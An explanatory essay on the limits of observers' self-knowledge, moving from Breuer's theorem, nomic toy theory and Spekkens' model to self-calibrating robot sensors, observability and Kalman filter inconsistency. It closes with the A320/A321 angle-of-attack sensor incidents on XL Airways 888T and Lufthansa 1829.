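Aerts and Svozil reach related limits from different assumptions. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts asks whether an observer can find out that its own observations are perfect. An observer is perfect with respect to a property if it gives the right answer about that property in every state the observed system could be in. Aerts also requires that an observer who can test a property perfectly can test its opposite, by swapping the answers "yes" and "no". Suppose an observer tests whether it is itself perfect and gets the answer "no". If this observation is perfect, the answer should have been "yes". Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own perfectness, and therefore that no observer can perfectly observe its own complete state.

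A second observer could check the first without running into this loop. But the first observer would then have to observe the second one's conclusion, which raises the original question again, and the second observer cannot certify itself. Aerts stresses that real observers can still observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success. They cannot, however, observe whether a given observation was perfect.

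Wolpert's proof is open to the objection that an observer can know something without being able to swap its answers. Breuer's theorem doesn't require that ability. It also restricts self-knowledge less, because it allows the apparatus to have perfect access to its own state. It puts the limit at the boundary between the apparatus and the rest of the system it belongs to.

Svozil's argument starts from disturbance, since a system that measures part of itself has to interact with that part and thereby change it. He represents the change by a function δ that alters every possible outcome, so that δ(o) never equals o. A measurement that applied to itself would have to return an outcome o with o = δ(o), but no such outcome exists. Svozil points out that in classical physics the disturbance can be made as small as one likes, for example by coupling a very light measuring pendulum to a very heavy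 one. Quantum mechanics rules this out, because an interaction must exchange at least one quantum of action. Breuer's limit still holds in the two-bit example, even though the apparatus there can copy the outside bit without disturbing it at all.

### Correlations an observer cannot see

In quantum mechanics, the state of a whole system can include correlations that cannot be determined from the states of its parts. These are called EPR correlations, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Breuer concludes, as a corollary, that an observer cannot measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system.

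Take a particle with two basic states, 0 and 1, and an apparatus with a pointer that can also be at 0 or 1. If the particle starts in an equal superposition of its two states and the pointer copies it, the joint state is

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

where the first digit is the particle and the second is the pointer. Compare this with a statistical mixture, in which the pair is in |00⟩ with probability one half and in |11⟩ with probability one half. The two joint states are physically different. An outside observer can measure a quantity Q of the pair that is certain to be +1 in the superposition but comes out as +1 or −1 equally often in the mixture. The difference lies in what physicists call interference terms.

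Breuer finds the restriction to the apparatus using the partial trace, an operation that averages over everything outside the apparatus. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* points out that he adopts this as an assumption. Both joint states then give a pointer at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so by the theorem the apparatus cannot tell the superposition from the mixture. It may therefore systematically mistake a superposition that includes itself for a state without interference. Breuer calls this "subjective decoherence". Unlike ordinary decoherence, in which interaction with the surroundings makes interference practically undetectable, it requires only that the observer belong to the joint system.

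In a third joint state, (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, the pointer always disagrees with the particle, yet the partial trace gives the pointer the same state as before. The apparatus therefore cannot determine from its own state whether its record of the particle is correct or always wrong.

*Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse* reports that Breuer did not think subjective decoherence could explain why an individual measurement appears to have one definite result. If the mixture only expresses ignorance, the pointer in any single run is definitely at 0 or definitely at 1, and neither is the half-and-half state that the partial trace gives for the superposition. The restrictions differ, so the theorem does not apply to the single run. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* goes further and argues that an observer who goes through many runs event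 by event could distinguish the superposition from the mixture.

This stronger objection seems doubtful. Suppose the apparatus has a light that comes on whenever the pointer has a definite position, whether 0 or 1. Because quantum evolution is linear, each component of a superposition evolves as it would on its own, so the light also comes on when the pointer is in a superposition of 0 and 1. The restricted states can therefore differ without the apparatus being able to register the difference.

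### Albert's self-measuring automaton

Before Breuer's paper, the philosopher David Albert described a machine that seems to have more information about itself than anyone else could have. According to *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, his result is that a quantum automaton can, in a certain sense, overcome a restriction on what it can predict if it measures something about itself.

A simple version adds a second register to the apparatus above. The pointer has already copied the particle, and the pair is in the superposition for which Q is certain to be +1. The second register now measures Q, which leaves the pair unchanged because the result is certain. The automaton can then predict from its pointer what a measurement of the particle would show, and from its second register that a measurement of Q would give +1. Each prediction would be correct if tested.

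The particle's state and Q are incompatible observables, meaning that no quantum state makes the results of both certain. An outside observer who knows that Q is +1 can only guess the particle's state. If that observer reads the pointer to find out, the observer also becomes correlated with it, and Q is no longer certain to be +1. Only the automaton can predict both results, and telling anyone else the particle's state would also make Q uncertain.

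Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, accepts that the values of two incompatible observables can both be predicted and measured in this way, but denies that anyone can know both at once. The textbook rule for assigning values shows how a correct prediction might not amount to knowledge of a value. On that rule, a quantity has a value only when the state makes the result of measuring it certain. In the automaton's superposition, Q has a value but the particle's state does not. The pointer correctly predicts the result of a measurement, but there is no present value to know. Albert's description of the case is harder to dismiss on interpretations of quantum mechanics that give the pointer a definite position all along.

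On either reading, the automaton is not a counterexample to Breuer's theorem. The second register measures a pair that it is not part of, and the whole system now includes that register. If the particle had flipped after the measurements, both registers would be unchanged and the pointer's prediction would be wrong. The automaton's predictions depend on the assumption that the particle has not flipped.

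In relational quantum mechanics, a system has properties only relative to other systems. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) adopts the axiom that a system cannot measure itself, because critics have challenged whether the relevant theorems apply to self-measurement. This axiom is much stronger than Breuer's theorem, under which an apparatus can have a complete record of its own state without that record showing which of several wholes it belongs to.

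## What an observer made of classical particles can learn

Breuer's theorem holds whatever the laws of motion are, so it doesn't determine how much an observer can learn about an object outside itself, which depends on how the two can interact. In *The View from Within*, Gonda and colleagues work out the answer for one simple set of laws. Their model, nomic toy theory, is deterministic and contains only classical particles. Every particle has an exact position and momentum at all times, but many observers in the model cannot find out both.

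### Particles, records and ready states

In the smallest version that Gonda and colleagues illustrate, positions and momenta can only be 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 2. A single particle then has nine possible states.

An interaction must obey two rules. Each new position or momentum has to be a sum of multiples of the old ones, possibly with a constant added. The interaction must also preserve the Poisson brackets, which are numbers that classical mechanics assigns to pairs of quantities. For a particle with position x and momentum p,

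{x, p} = 1, {p, x} = −1, {x, x} = {p, p} = 0.

The bracket between quantities of two different particles is 0, and brackets of sums multiply out like ordinary products. Real classical motion also preserves the brackets. The rule about sums, however, covers free particles and ideal springs but not all of classical mechanics.

Two quantities are compatible if their bracket is 0. The position and momentum of one particle are incompatible, while the positions of two particles are compatible. The difference between two particles' positions is also compatible with the sum of their momenta, because {x₁ − x₂, p₁ + p₂} = 1 − 1 = 0.

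The observer is also made of particles. Its manifest variable is the part of its state that serves as its record. This variable can be a constant, which carries no information; half of the observer's state, such as the positions of its particles without their momenta; or the complete state.

A measurement also needs an apparatus, and the ready state describes what the observer knows about it beforehand. The observer may know none of the apparatus's state, half of it (typically the positions) or all of it. In the examples below, the apparatus is one or two pointer particles, which carry the observer's record after the interaction.

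### Measuring a position

Take an object with position x and momentum p, and a pointer with position X and momentum P. The pointer starts at X = 0, and its momentum could be anything. The interaction that measures the object's position has these effects:

- the pointer's position becomes X + x;
- the object's momentum becomes p − P;
- the object's position and the pointer's momentum stay the same.

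If the object starts with position 2 and momentum 1, the pointer ends at 2, which correctly records the object's position. The object's momentum ends at 1, 0 or 2, depending on whether the pointer's momentum was 0, 1 or 2. Since the observer doesn't know the pointer's momentum, it cannot work out how much the object's momentum changed.

The interaction cannot leave the object's momentum unchanged. If the pointer's position became X + x while the object's momentum stayed at p, their Poisson bracket would be {X + x, p} = {x, p} = 1, but quantities of two different particles must have bracket 0. Changing the object's momentum to p − P adds {X, −P} = −1, which brings the bracket back to 0.

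The observer could correct for the disturbance if it knew the pointer's momentum, P. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), who introduced the model in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, consider measuring P first. A third particle can do this, but the measurement shifts the pointer's position by the third particle's own unknown momentum, so the pointer no longer starts from a known position. A fourth particle could measure the third particle's momentum, but its own unknown momentum would cause the same problem.

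The observer could also use two pointers in turn, one for the object's momentum and one for its position. Suppose the object starts with position 1 and momentum 2. The first pointer has momentum 1. It records the object's momentum as 2 and shifts the object's position from 1 to 2. The second pointer has momentum 2. It records the new position as 2 and shifts the object's momentum from 2 to 0. Together, the two pointers give the object's complete state between the measurements, position 2 and momentum 2. But the observer knows only the object's momentum before the measurements and only its position after them.

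This is why, as Fankhauser and colleagues point out, the usual claim that classical measurements can be arbitrarily precise assumes that the observer knows the initial momentum of its instrument.

### Past, future and repeatable measurement

The two-pointer example shows that what an observer can learn about a quantity depends on the moment in question. Gonda and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning. An observer learns about the past, or retrodicts, if its record fixes the value a quantity had before the interaction. It learns about the future, or predicts, if the record fixes the value the quantity has afterwards. A measurement is repeatable if the object retains the value revealed, so that a second observer who makes the same measurement immediately afterwards finds the same value.

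With three kinds of record, three kinds of ready state and three kinds of learning, there are 27 cases. An observer with a constant record learns nothing in nine of them. The results for the other 18 are:

| Observer's record | Known about the apparatus beforehand | Past | Future | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half its state | Nothing | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half its state | Half | Half | Half | Half |
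| Half its state | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Complete state | Nothing | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Complete state | Half | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Complete state | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" means the observer can learn any set of quantities that are compatible with each other, but can't learn incompatible ones together. For a single particle, it can learn the position, the momentum or their sum, but only one of these per measurement. Gonda and colleagues call any such limit an epistemic horizon.

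### The swap

An observer whose record is its complete state can learn everything about an object's past without knowing anything about the apparatus. It does this through an interaction that swaps its state with the object's. If the object starts with position 2 and momentum 1, and the observer starts with position 0 and momentum 2, the observer ends with position 2 and momentum 1, so its record is an exact copy of the object's initial state.

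The object, however, now has position 0 and momentum 2, so nothing of its former state remains in it. A second observer who performed another swap would find the first observer's old state. The first observer no longer knows that state, because the new record has replaced the old one, so it knows exactly where the object was before the swap but nothing about where it is now.

If the observer's record is only its position, the swap still puts the object's whole state into the observer, but only the position is recorded. This is why the first row of the table has "half" under the past.

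### Why prediction needs a ready state

The swap does not let the observer predict the object's state, and neither does any other interaction when the observer knows nothing about the apparatus beforehand. The object and the apparatus each have nine possible states, which makes 81 combinations. A reversible interaction only rearranges these combinations, so if all 81 were possible before, all 81 are possible after. Every possible record can then occur with every possible state of the object, so the record gives no information about the object's present state.

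Gonda and colleagues note that this argument applies to any theory with reversible dynamics. The argument also rules out repeatable measurement, because the observer could have predicted any value that remains in the object.

If the observer knows the pointer's position beforehand, only 27 of the 81 combinations are possible at the start, and so only 27 are possible at the end. The record can therefore be correlated with the object. In the position measurement above, the pointer's final position always equals the object's.

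Learning about the past is easier than predicting the future because the information only has to end up in the observer. A prediction requires it to be in both the record and the object.

### Complete self-knowledge and the limit on repeatable measurement

The fifth row of the table is the most surprising. An observer whose record is its own complete state, and which knows half of the apparatus's state beforehand, can learn everything about the past and everything about the future, but it can learn only half by repeatable measurement.

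A single interaction shows how this is possible. It uses two pointers, A and B, with positions that start at 0 and unknown momenta P_A and P_B. The pointers keep their momenta, and the other quantities change as follows:

- the object's position becomes x + P_B and its momentum becomes p − P_A;
- pointer A's position becomes x + P_B;
- pointer B's position becomes p.

This is a simple case of a construction that, according to Gonda and colleagues, the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested to them. Suppose the object starts with position 2 and momentum 1, and that P_A = 1 and P_B = -1. The object ends with position 1 and momentum 0, and both pointers end at position 1. The observer's record is its complete state, so it includes the pointers' momenta. The object's old position is A's position minus P_B, which is 2, and its old momentum is B's position, which is 1. Its new position is A's position,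 which is 1, and its new momentum is B's position minus P_A, which is 0. The observer now knows the object's exact state both before and after the interaction.

The two states are different, though. A second observer who repeated the measurement with fresh pointers would find that the object had position 1 and momentum 0, so the measurement isn't repeatable.

A cleverer interaction would not help. Suppose some repeatable measurement revealed both x and p. The object's final position could not depend on the apparatus's unknown momenta, or a second measurement might give a different answer. It would have to be x plus some combination of the apparatus's known initial positions. For the observer to read off p, its final state would also have to contain a quantity equal to p plus some combination of the same known positions. Those positions are compatible with one another, so the bracket between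 the two quantities would be {x, p} = 1. But one quantity belongs to the object and the other to the observer, so their bracket has to be 0.

The contradiction goes away if the observer also knows the pointers' momenta beforehand. When P_A and P_B are both 0, the same interaction leaves the object unchanged, and A's position records x while B's position records p. These two positions are enough, so the record doesn't have to include the observer's complete state. This doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem, since the ready state rules out most of the joint states in advance. But if its record is only half of its state, the observer needs at least twice as many particles as the object has to learn everything about it.

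These results correct the claim, in the earlier paper by Fankhauser and colleagues, that an observer with direct access to its own complete state could escape the limit. The claim is true when the observer wants to know only the past or only the future, but false for repeatable measurements. For those, the two kinds of non-constant record give the same results throughout the table, and what the observer can learn depends only on how much it knows about the apparatus beforehand.

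The observer in the fifth row also cannot reliably put an object into an exact state of its choice, although it can find out exactly which state the object has ended up in. For example, it could swap in a particle that it knows to be at position 0. It would then know the object's position without consulting its record, but the momentum would be whatever the particle happened to have.

In the model, an observer either knows a momentum exactly or knows nothing about it. But a real pointer's momentum usually lies in a narrow range, and someone who knows that range also knows roughly how much the pointer disturbed the object. Svozil noted that classical physics allows such disturbances to be arbitrarily small. The model therefore does not show that ordinary instruments can reveal only half of an object's state, though it does suggest that learning more than half depends on what users already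 know about their instruments.

### What the observer must know besides its record

The same pointer reading of 2 supports different conclusions about an object's position, depending on where the pointer started and what the interaction added to it. If the pointer started at 0 and the interaction added the object's position, that position was 2. If it started at 1, the position was 1. If the interaction added the object's momentum instead, the reading gives no information about position. And if the pointer could have started anywhere, the reading is compatible with every position the object could have had.

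Gonda and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn from a record only if the observer already knows which interaction took place and which states the apparatus could have started in. They call this non-empirical knowledge.

Measuring with an ordinary thermometer requires the same kind of knowledge. Suppose a thermometer at 20 degrees is put into a small cup of water that needs as much heat to warm by one degree as the thermometer does. If the thermometer settles at 40, the water was originally at 60. If the thermometer had started at 0, the same reading would mean that the water was originally at 80. To work out the water's original temperature, one has to know the thermometer's starting temperature and how heat flows between the two.

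The model treats prior knowledge of the object and of the apparatus differently. If the observer already knows something about the object, Gonda and colleagues require an earlier interaction to account for it, and they count that interaction as part of the measurement. They do not require this for knowledge of the apparatus. This is a reasonable way to study a single measurement, but it means that the observer's background assumptions never come from a measurement in the model.

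To confirm that a pointer is at 0 and will stay there, the observer could measure the pointer's position with a second pointer, but it would have to know where the second pointer started. An observer whose record is its complete state could instead swap states with the pointer, which requires no ready state. It would learn that the pointer had been at 0, but the pointer would now be in the observer's former state, of which no record remains, so the observer would no longer know the pointer's position. An observer in this model can therefore test any particular apparatus, but for the apparatus to remain usable after the test, the observer must rely on another one that it hasn't tested.

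Gonda and colleagues accept that all such knowledge depends on the apparatus having started in one of the assumed states. They consider the ready state a working hypothesis that an observer cannot prove by deduction but may support with inductive evidence.

### The comparison with Spekkens' toy theory

The "half" in the table has a precedent in quantum foundations. In *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states*, the physicist Robert Spekkens built a theory on the knowledge balance principle: when an observer knows as much as possible about a system's state, the amount it knows equals the amount it doesn't know. His simplest system has four possible states, so the answers to two yes/no questions are enough to identify its state, but an observer can know only one of those answers.

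This is a system whose position and momentum can each be 0 or 1. The observer can know the position, the momentum or whether the two are equal, but only one of these at a time. Each has two possible answers, so there are six states of maximal knowledge. According to *Is the quantum state real?* (2014), this theory qualitatively reproduces the behaviour of a spin-1/2 particle, such as an electron, when experimenters prepare and measure its spin along three perpendicular axes.

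Spekkens postulated the principle. *Is the quantum state real?* describes it as "imposed by hand", but adds that it could easily arise from a lack of fine control over the system. Nomic toy theory has the same states and reversible dynamics as Spekkens' theory, but does not assume the principle. Instead, the principle follows for certain kinds of observers, including those who measure repeatably with a half-known apparatus.

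However, the derivation assumes something very similar to its conclusion. The observer can know only half of the object's state because it knows only half of the apparatus's state, and the principle fails if the apparatus is fully known. No process in the model can make a ready state more informative, so observers who start with half-known apparatus can never obtain apparatus they know more fully. The model therefore explains how the restriction passes from one system to another, but not why any apparatus was subject to it in the first place. Gonda and colleagues acknowledge that the principle "does not come for free" and depends above all on this assumption about ready states.

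The resemblance to quantum mechanics is also partial. When positions and momenta can each take an odd number of values, as in the examples with 0, 1 and 2, the principle leads to the stabiliser theory, a part of quantum mechanics with a limited set of states and measurements. In both toy theories, every measurement has a predetermined outcome that does not depend on what else the observer measures. No theory with this property can reproduce all of quantum mechanics.

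### Choice, other observers and the origin of ready states

An observer in the model does not choose what to measure. The interaction is given from outside, and Gonda and colleagues state that their framework cannot represent an observer choosing an interaction in which it takes part. In *Toys can't play*, Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022) examine what happens when one tries to add choice to Spekkens' theory. They model an agent as a physical memory and find that its options are very limited. For example, if the four states of the simplest system are numbered 1 to 4, then "1 or 2" and "1 or 3" are both states of maximal knowledge. An agent with a bit in its memory cannot follow the rule "prepare '1 or 2' if the bit is 0 and '1 or 3' if it is 1", because the laws of the theory do not allow the interaction this would require.

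Gonda and colleagues also consider only one observer at a time and leave open how several observers could combine their records. Hausmann and colleagues partly answer this for Spekkens' theory. They model physical agents who reason about each other's measurements in versions of thought experiments that lead to contradictions in quantum mechanics, and find no contradictions in Spekkens' theory.

The largest gap is in explaining where ready states come from. The 2024 paper justified them by arguing that an observer has direct access to its own record, so it could look at its pointer and measure only if the pointer was at 0. Gonda and colleagues now reject this argument for two reasons. The pointer might not be at 0, and the more values it could have, the less often the plan would succeed. More seriously, an interaction that depends on the pointer's initial position can violate the model's laws,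 which is similar to what Hausmann and colleagues found for conditional preparations.

No process within the model can create a ready state from an unconstrained one, so ready states must come from outside the model. Gonda and colleagues suggest that the source might be the low entropy of the early universe, or a dependable supply of systems in similar states, such as the sunlight that living things use. They leave the question largely unanswered, but their results about what an observer can learn do not depend on the answer.

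## Robots and aircraft that check their own sensors

In the model of Gonda and colleagues, an observer can test an apparatus and keep it usable only by relying on another, untested apparatus. Ordinary instruments are often easier to test, because many of a sensor's errors stay the same when the sensor turns or moves. An agent that can move its sensors, or has several, can therefore find some of their errors without an outside standard.

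### The reversal test

A tilt sensor on a table reads 0.7 degrees. Some of this may be the slope of the table, and some may be bias, a constant error that the sensor adds to every reading. Its user now turns the sensor round by 180 degrees on the same spot. The slope runs the other way relative to the sensor, so its sign changes, but the bias stays the same. If the new reading is −0.5, then

slope + bias = 0.7

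−slope + bias = −0.5

Adding the equations gives a bias of 0.1, and subtracting them gives a slope of 0.6. A slope of 0.7 with no bias also fits the first reading, but it gives −0.7 for the second.

Machinists use the same method. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Reversal techniques in measurement* describes a machine that measures the upright edge of a granite square to check whether its own axes are perpendicular. A speck of debris under the square tilts it, which affects the reading in the same way as axes that aren't perpendicular. Measuring again with the square reversed changes the sign of the unwanted error, so averaging the two readings removes it. Evans, Hocken and Estler surveyed many such techniques in *Self-Calibration*, all ways to measure a part accurately without comparing it to an externally calibrated object.

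The test assumes that the turn was exact and that the bias did not change. If the warmth of a hand raises the bias from 0.1 to 0.3 during the turn, the second reading is −0.3, and the calculation gives a bias of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5. The two readings alone cannot reveal the mistake. If the bias stays at 0.3, turning the sensor back reveals it, because the sensor then reads 0.9 instead of 0.7. But if the bias is always 0.1 facing one way and 0.3 facing the other, the third reading is 0.7 again and the error goes undetected.

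Some errors remain undetected even when a sensor is reversed perfectly. Suppose a sensor exaggerates every slope by 20% and also has a bias of 0.1. On a slope of 0.5, it reads 0.7 one way and −0.5 the other. A sensor with the same bias but no exaggeration gives the same two readings on a slope of 0.6. A user who can only turn the sensor around cannot tell these two cases apart.

### Observability

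Control theory has a general account of which unknowns an agent can recover. A system is observable if its outputs over some finite period, together with its known inputs, determine the state it started in. For the tilt sensor, the state consists of two numbers, the slope and the bias. Each reading is a weighted sum of the two, with weights (1, 1) before the turn and (−1, 1) after it. Stacking these rows gives the observability matrix:

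| | Slope | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 1 | 1 |
| After the turn | −1 | 1 |

A change in the state is invisible if it leaves every reading the same. With only the first row, raising the slope by 0.1 and lowering the bias by 0.1 is invisible, because 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. In the second row the same change lowers the reading by 0.2, so the reversal makes it visible. *T-ESKF* (2025) and other work on navigation call the set of invisible changes the unobservable subspace. If the state evolves between readings, each row must also include the effect of that evolution. For a linear system with x(k+1) = A x(k) and output y(k) = C x(k), the rows are C, CA, CA² and so on.

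Whether a system is observable depends on what its user does, since the turn supplied the second row, and on which unknowns the model includes. If the sensor's scale is known, readings taken before and after a reversal determine both the slope and the bias. If the scale is also unknown, the readings determine the bias and the product of scale and slope, but not the scale or the slope separately. A proof that a robot can calibrate itself therefore covers only the kinds of error that its designers included in the model.

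### What a robot's own motion reveals

Many robots and drones navigate with a camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU). The IMU contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration together with the pull of gravity. Hesch, Kottas and colleagues explain in *Consistency Analysis and Improvement of Vision-aided Inertial Navigation* that the two sensors complement each other because the IMU tracks fast motion accurately over short periods, while the camera gives the displacement between two views, though not its scale.

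A robot's camera can reveal bias in its gyroscope. If the robot is parked and the gyroscope reads half a degree of rotation per second while every landmark stays still in the image, that reading is bias. This check assumes that the landmarks are fixed, so a robot whose camera was pointed at the side of a moving train would misjudge the bias.

Accelerometers are harder to check. On a parked robot, a sideways reading of 0.17 metres per second squared could be bias or gravity acting on a robot that leans by one degree. Tipping the robot separates the two, because it changes gravity's direction relative to the accelerometer but leaves the bias unchanged. Hesch and colleagues report Martinelli's result that a robot with these sensors can determine the biases of both instruments, its velocity, and its roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward tilt). They model the biases as drifting at random, so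 the robot has to keep estimating them.

The robot can even work out how its sensors are mounted. *Visual-Inertial Sensor Fusion* (Kelly and Sukhatme, 2011) describes an algorithm that finds the position and orientation of the camera relative to the IMU, a calibration that normally takes time and additional equipment. *Observability Analysis and Keyframe-Based Filtering for Visual Inertial Odometry with Full Self-Calibration* (Huai, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for cameras that record each image row by row, the internal parameters of both sensors, their relative position and the camera's timing are all observable under general motion.

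"General motion" is an important condition. Some simple movements reveal too little:

- If the robot moves without turning, the camera and the IMU travel along identical paths, so the distance between them leaves no trace in the data. The robot also cannot separate a lean from an accelerometer bias.
- If it turns about only one axis, it cannot find the part of the offset that lies along that axis. A wheeled robot on a flat floor therefore cannot tell how far its camera is above its IMU.
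- If its velocity is constant, it cannot find the scale of the scene. Passing a landmark 10 metres away at 1 metre per second produces the same images as passing one 20 metres away at 2 metres per second, and the accelerometers register only gravity in both cases.

*Online Self-Calibration for Visual-Inertial Navigation* (Yang, Geneva and colleagues, 2023) analyses such degenerate motions for a full set of calibration parameters. A drone can avoid them by twisting and accelerating, but a wheeled robot may be unable to make the motion it needs.

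The robot cannot work out its absolute position or heading, however it moves. If the robot, its whole path and every landmark were shifted ten metres east, every image and inertial reading would stay the same. The same is true of a shift north, a shift upwards, or a rotation of the entire scene about the vertical. Hesch and colleagues derive these four unobservable directions. Tilting the scene would change the accelerometer readings, because gravity would pull in a different direction relative to the scene.

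The robot can determine one of the four by using outside information, such as a satellite signal, a compass or a landmark whose position it already knows, or by making an assumption. The review *Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2019) reports that height becomes observable when a downward-looking camera measures points on horizontal planes. The robot assumes that the points lie on a level surface, and its height estimate would be wrong if they did not.

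### Filters that become too certain of their heading

The robot's measurements give no information about its absolute heading, so its uncertainty about heading should never fall below its initial value. *An Observability-Constrained Magnetic Field-Aided Inertial Navigation System* (2024) states this requirement for any navigation system that measures only relative motion, provided the initial errors are uncorrelated. The standard software violates the requirement by letting the uncertainty fall below its initial value.

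That software is the extended Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of every unknown and a covariance describing how large the errors are likely to be and how they relate to one another. Because the geometry of rotation involves curves, the filter approximates each curved relation with a straight line around its current estimate. Hesch and colleagues call a filter consistent if its errors average zero and are no larger than its covariance implies.

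According to *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025), researchers first noticed the problem in a stationary robot. As the robot repeatedly measured the relative position of a new landmark, its reported uncertainty about its heading shrank without justification. The effect disappeared in later experiments that approximated the curves around the robot's true state. This is strong evidence that the point of approximation caused the problem, because the experimenters changed nothing else. A working robot cannot use this fix because it doesn't know its true state.

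The error arises because two quantities that should cancel do not cancel exactly. Suppose a stationary robot first places a landmark 10 metres straight ahead. If its heading is wrong by one degree, the landmark's position on its map is wrong by 17.5 centimetres sideways, and the covariance records this link. The two errors cancel in any later view of the landmark, so that view gives no information about heading. A second measurement then changes the estimated distance to 10.2 metres. When a third arrives, the filter calculates that a one-degree heading error would shift the landmark by 17.8 centimetres, but the covariance still contains the link based on 10 metres. The filter treats the remaining difference of about 3.5 millimetres as evidence about heading. The false gain in information from one measurement is tiny, but a camera supplies many measurements a second.

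Position does not have this problem. Moving the robot and the landmark one metre east leaves their relative position unchanged whether they are 10 metres apart or 10.2, so the cancellation is always exact. The standard filter therefore keeps three of the four unobservable directions and loses the one for heading. *State Estimation for Human Motion and Humanoid Locomotion* (2022) notes that optimisation-based estimators can have the same fault, because they also rely on straight-line approximations.

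False certainty does the most harm when the robot receives good information from another source. For example, a filter might report the robot's heading to within 1 degree when the real uncertainty is 5 degrees, while the robot also has a compass accurate to 3 degrees. The filter weights each source by the inverse square of its reported uncertainty, so it gives its own estimate 90% of the weight. With the correct uncertainty, it would give that estimate about 26%.

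Hesch and colleagues repair the filter by adjusting its approximations so that all four directions stay unobservable. In simulations and in experiments with a small camera and IMU, this made the filter more consistent and reduced its errors. An older repair keeps using the first estimate, so in the example it calculates with 10 metres even after the distance has changed to 10.2. *Robust Stereo Visual Inertial Odometry for Fast Autonomous Flight* (2017) prefers the method of Hesch and colleagues for a flying robot, because the older one depends heavily on an accurate initial estimate.

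More recent designs change the variables instead. *T-ESKF* transforms them so that the unobservable directions no longer depend on the estimated state, which makes it harmless to change the point of approximation. *Nonlinear Observer Design for Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026) describes a decade of work on filters whose equations incorporate the problem's symmetries, and reports that these filters perform better both in theory and in practice.

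These repairs stop the filter from becoming more certain of the robot's heading without an outside reference, but they do not provide the true heading. A robot can check for itself that its heading uncertainty does not fall without such a reference, because the check only compares two of the filter's own numbers. A filter that passes can still be overconfident for other reasons, such as a poor model of the robot's motion.

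### Several sensors and one shared cause

Another way to find an error is to carry more than one instrument. If two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a third allows a majority to decide which. Let each of three sensors fail once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that two fail together is about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

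A single sensor fails 1,000 times in a million, so the improvement is enormous. But it depends on independence. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that strikes all three, that cause alone produces

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 50 failures in a million,

and independent pairs add fewer than 3. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A fourth sensor of the same kind would not reduce the 50 if the shared cause struck it too.

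The 5% is also hard for an agent to measure using only its own sensors. Two sensors that fail for the same reason may show the same wrong value, so a log of their disagreements can reveal how often they fail separately but misses these shared failures. The calculation also treats failures as accidental, but an agent that can alter its own sensors could make them all agree.

### XL Airways 888T

Airbus A320-family aircraft have three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which oncoming air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Each sensor is a small vane that turns with the airflow. In the flight computers' usual mode, called normal law, automatic protections use these measurements to keep the aircraft from stalling.

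On 24 November 2008, workers at Perpignan in France rinsed dust off an A320 without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, and water entered at least two of them. Three days later, XL Airways flew the aircraft as flight 888T to check its systems before returning it to its owner, Air New Zealand. At about 32,000 feet the water froze and blocked sensors 1 and 2. The final report of BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, which James Albright quotes at length, gives the blocked positions as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors jammed at almost the same time and at nearly the same angle.

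The crew then tested the protections by slowing down and waiting for them to act. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that Airbus's manual requires crews to do this test at 10,000 feet or higher and to prepare for the protections to fail. This crew improvised it at about 4,000 feet and then levelled off at 3,000. The blocked sensors still indicated the angle of normal cruising flight, so the protections never acted. The cockpit display showed the speeds at which the protections should act, but the aircraft calculated those speeds from the same blocked sensors, so the displayed limits fell along with the airspeed.

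Sensor 3 was still working and triggered the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain lowered the nose and added thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The flight computers then switched to a more basic mode without automatic trim, and nobody reset the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the warning, killing all seven people on board. The BEA's explanation includes the ice, the improvised test and the crew's lack of suitable training.

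One comparison had detected a problem. An aircraft's weight can be calculated from its speed and angle of attack, which determine how much lift the wings produce, or from its take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The second calculation does not depend on the vanes, so ice in the vanes could not make the two weights agree. When the results diverged, the aircraft displayed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but the crew did not notice it.

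### Lufthansa 1829

Sensors 1 and 2 also froze on Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. This time the protections acted when they should not have. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, states that the flight recorder showed constant values of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees for the two sensors from about eight minutes after take-off.

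Whether a frozen value is dangerous can depend on the aircraft's speed. The angle at which the protection acts decreases as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, this limit fell to 4.2 degrees while the measured angle stayed at 4.5. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander pulled his control stick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower, at about 27,000 feet. For most of the next hour, the crew had to keep pulling back to hold that altitude.

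According to the BFU's report, the computers compare each sensor's value with the average of all three and reject any that deviates by more than a set threshold. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two for further calculations, so the third normally serves only as a check on the others.

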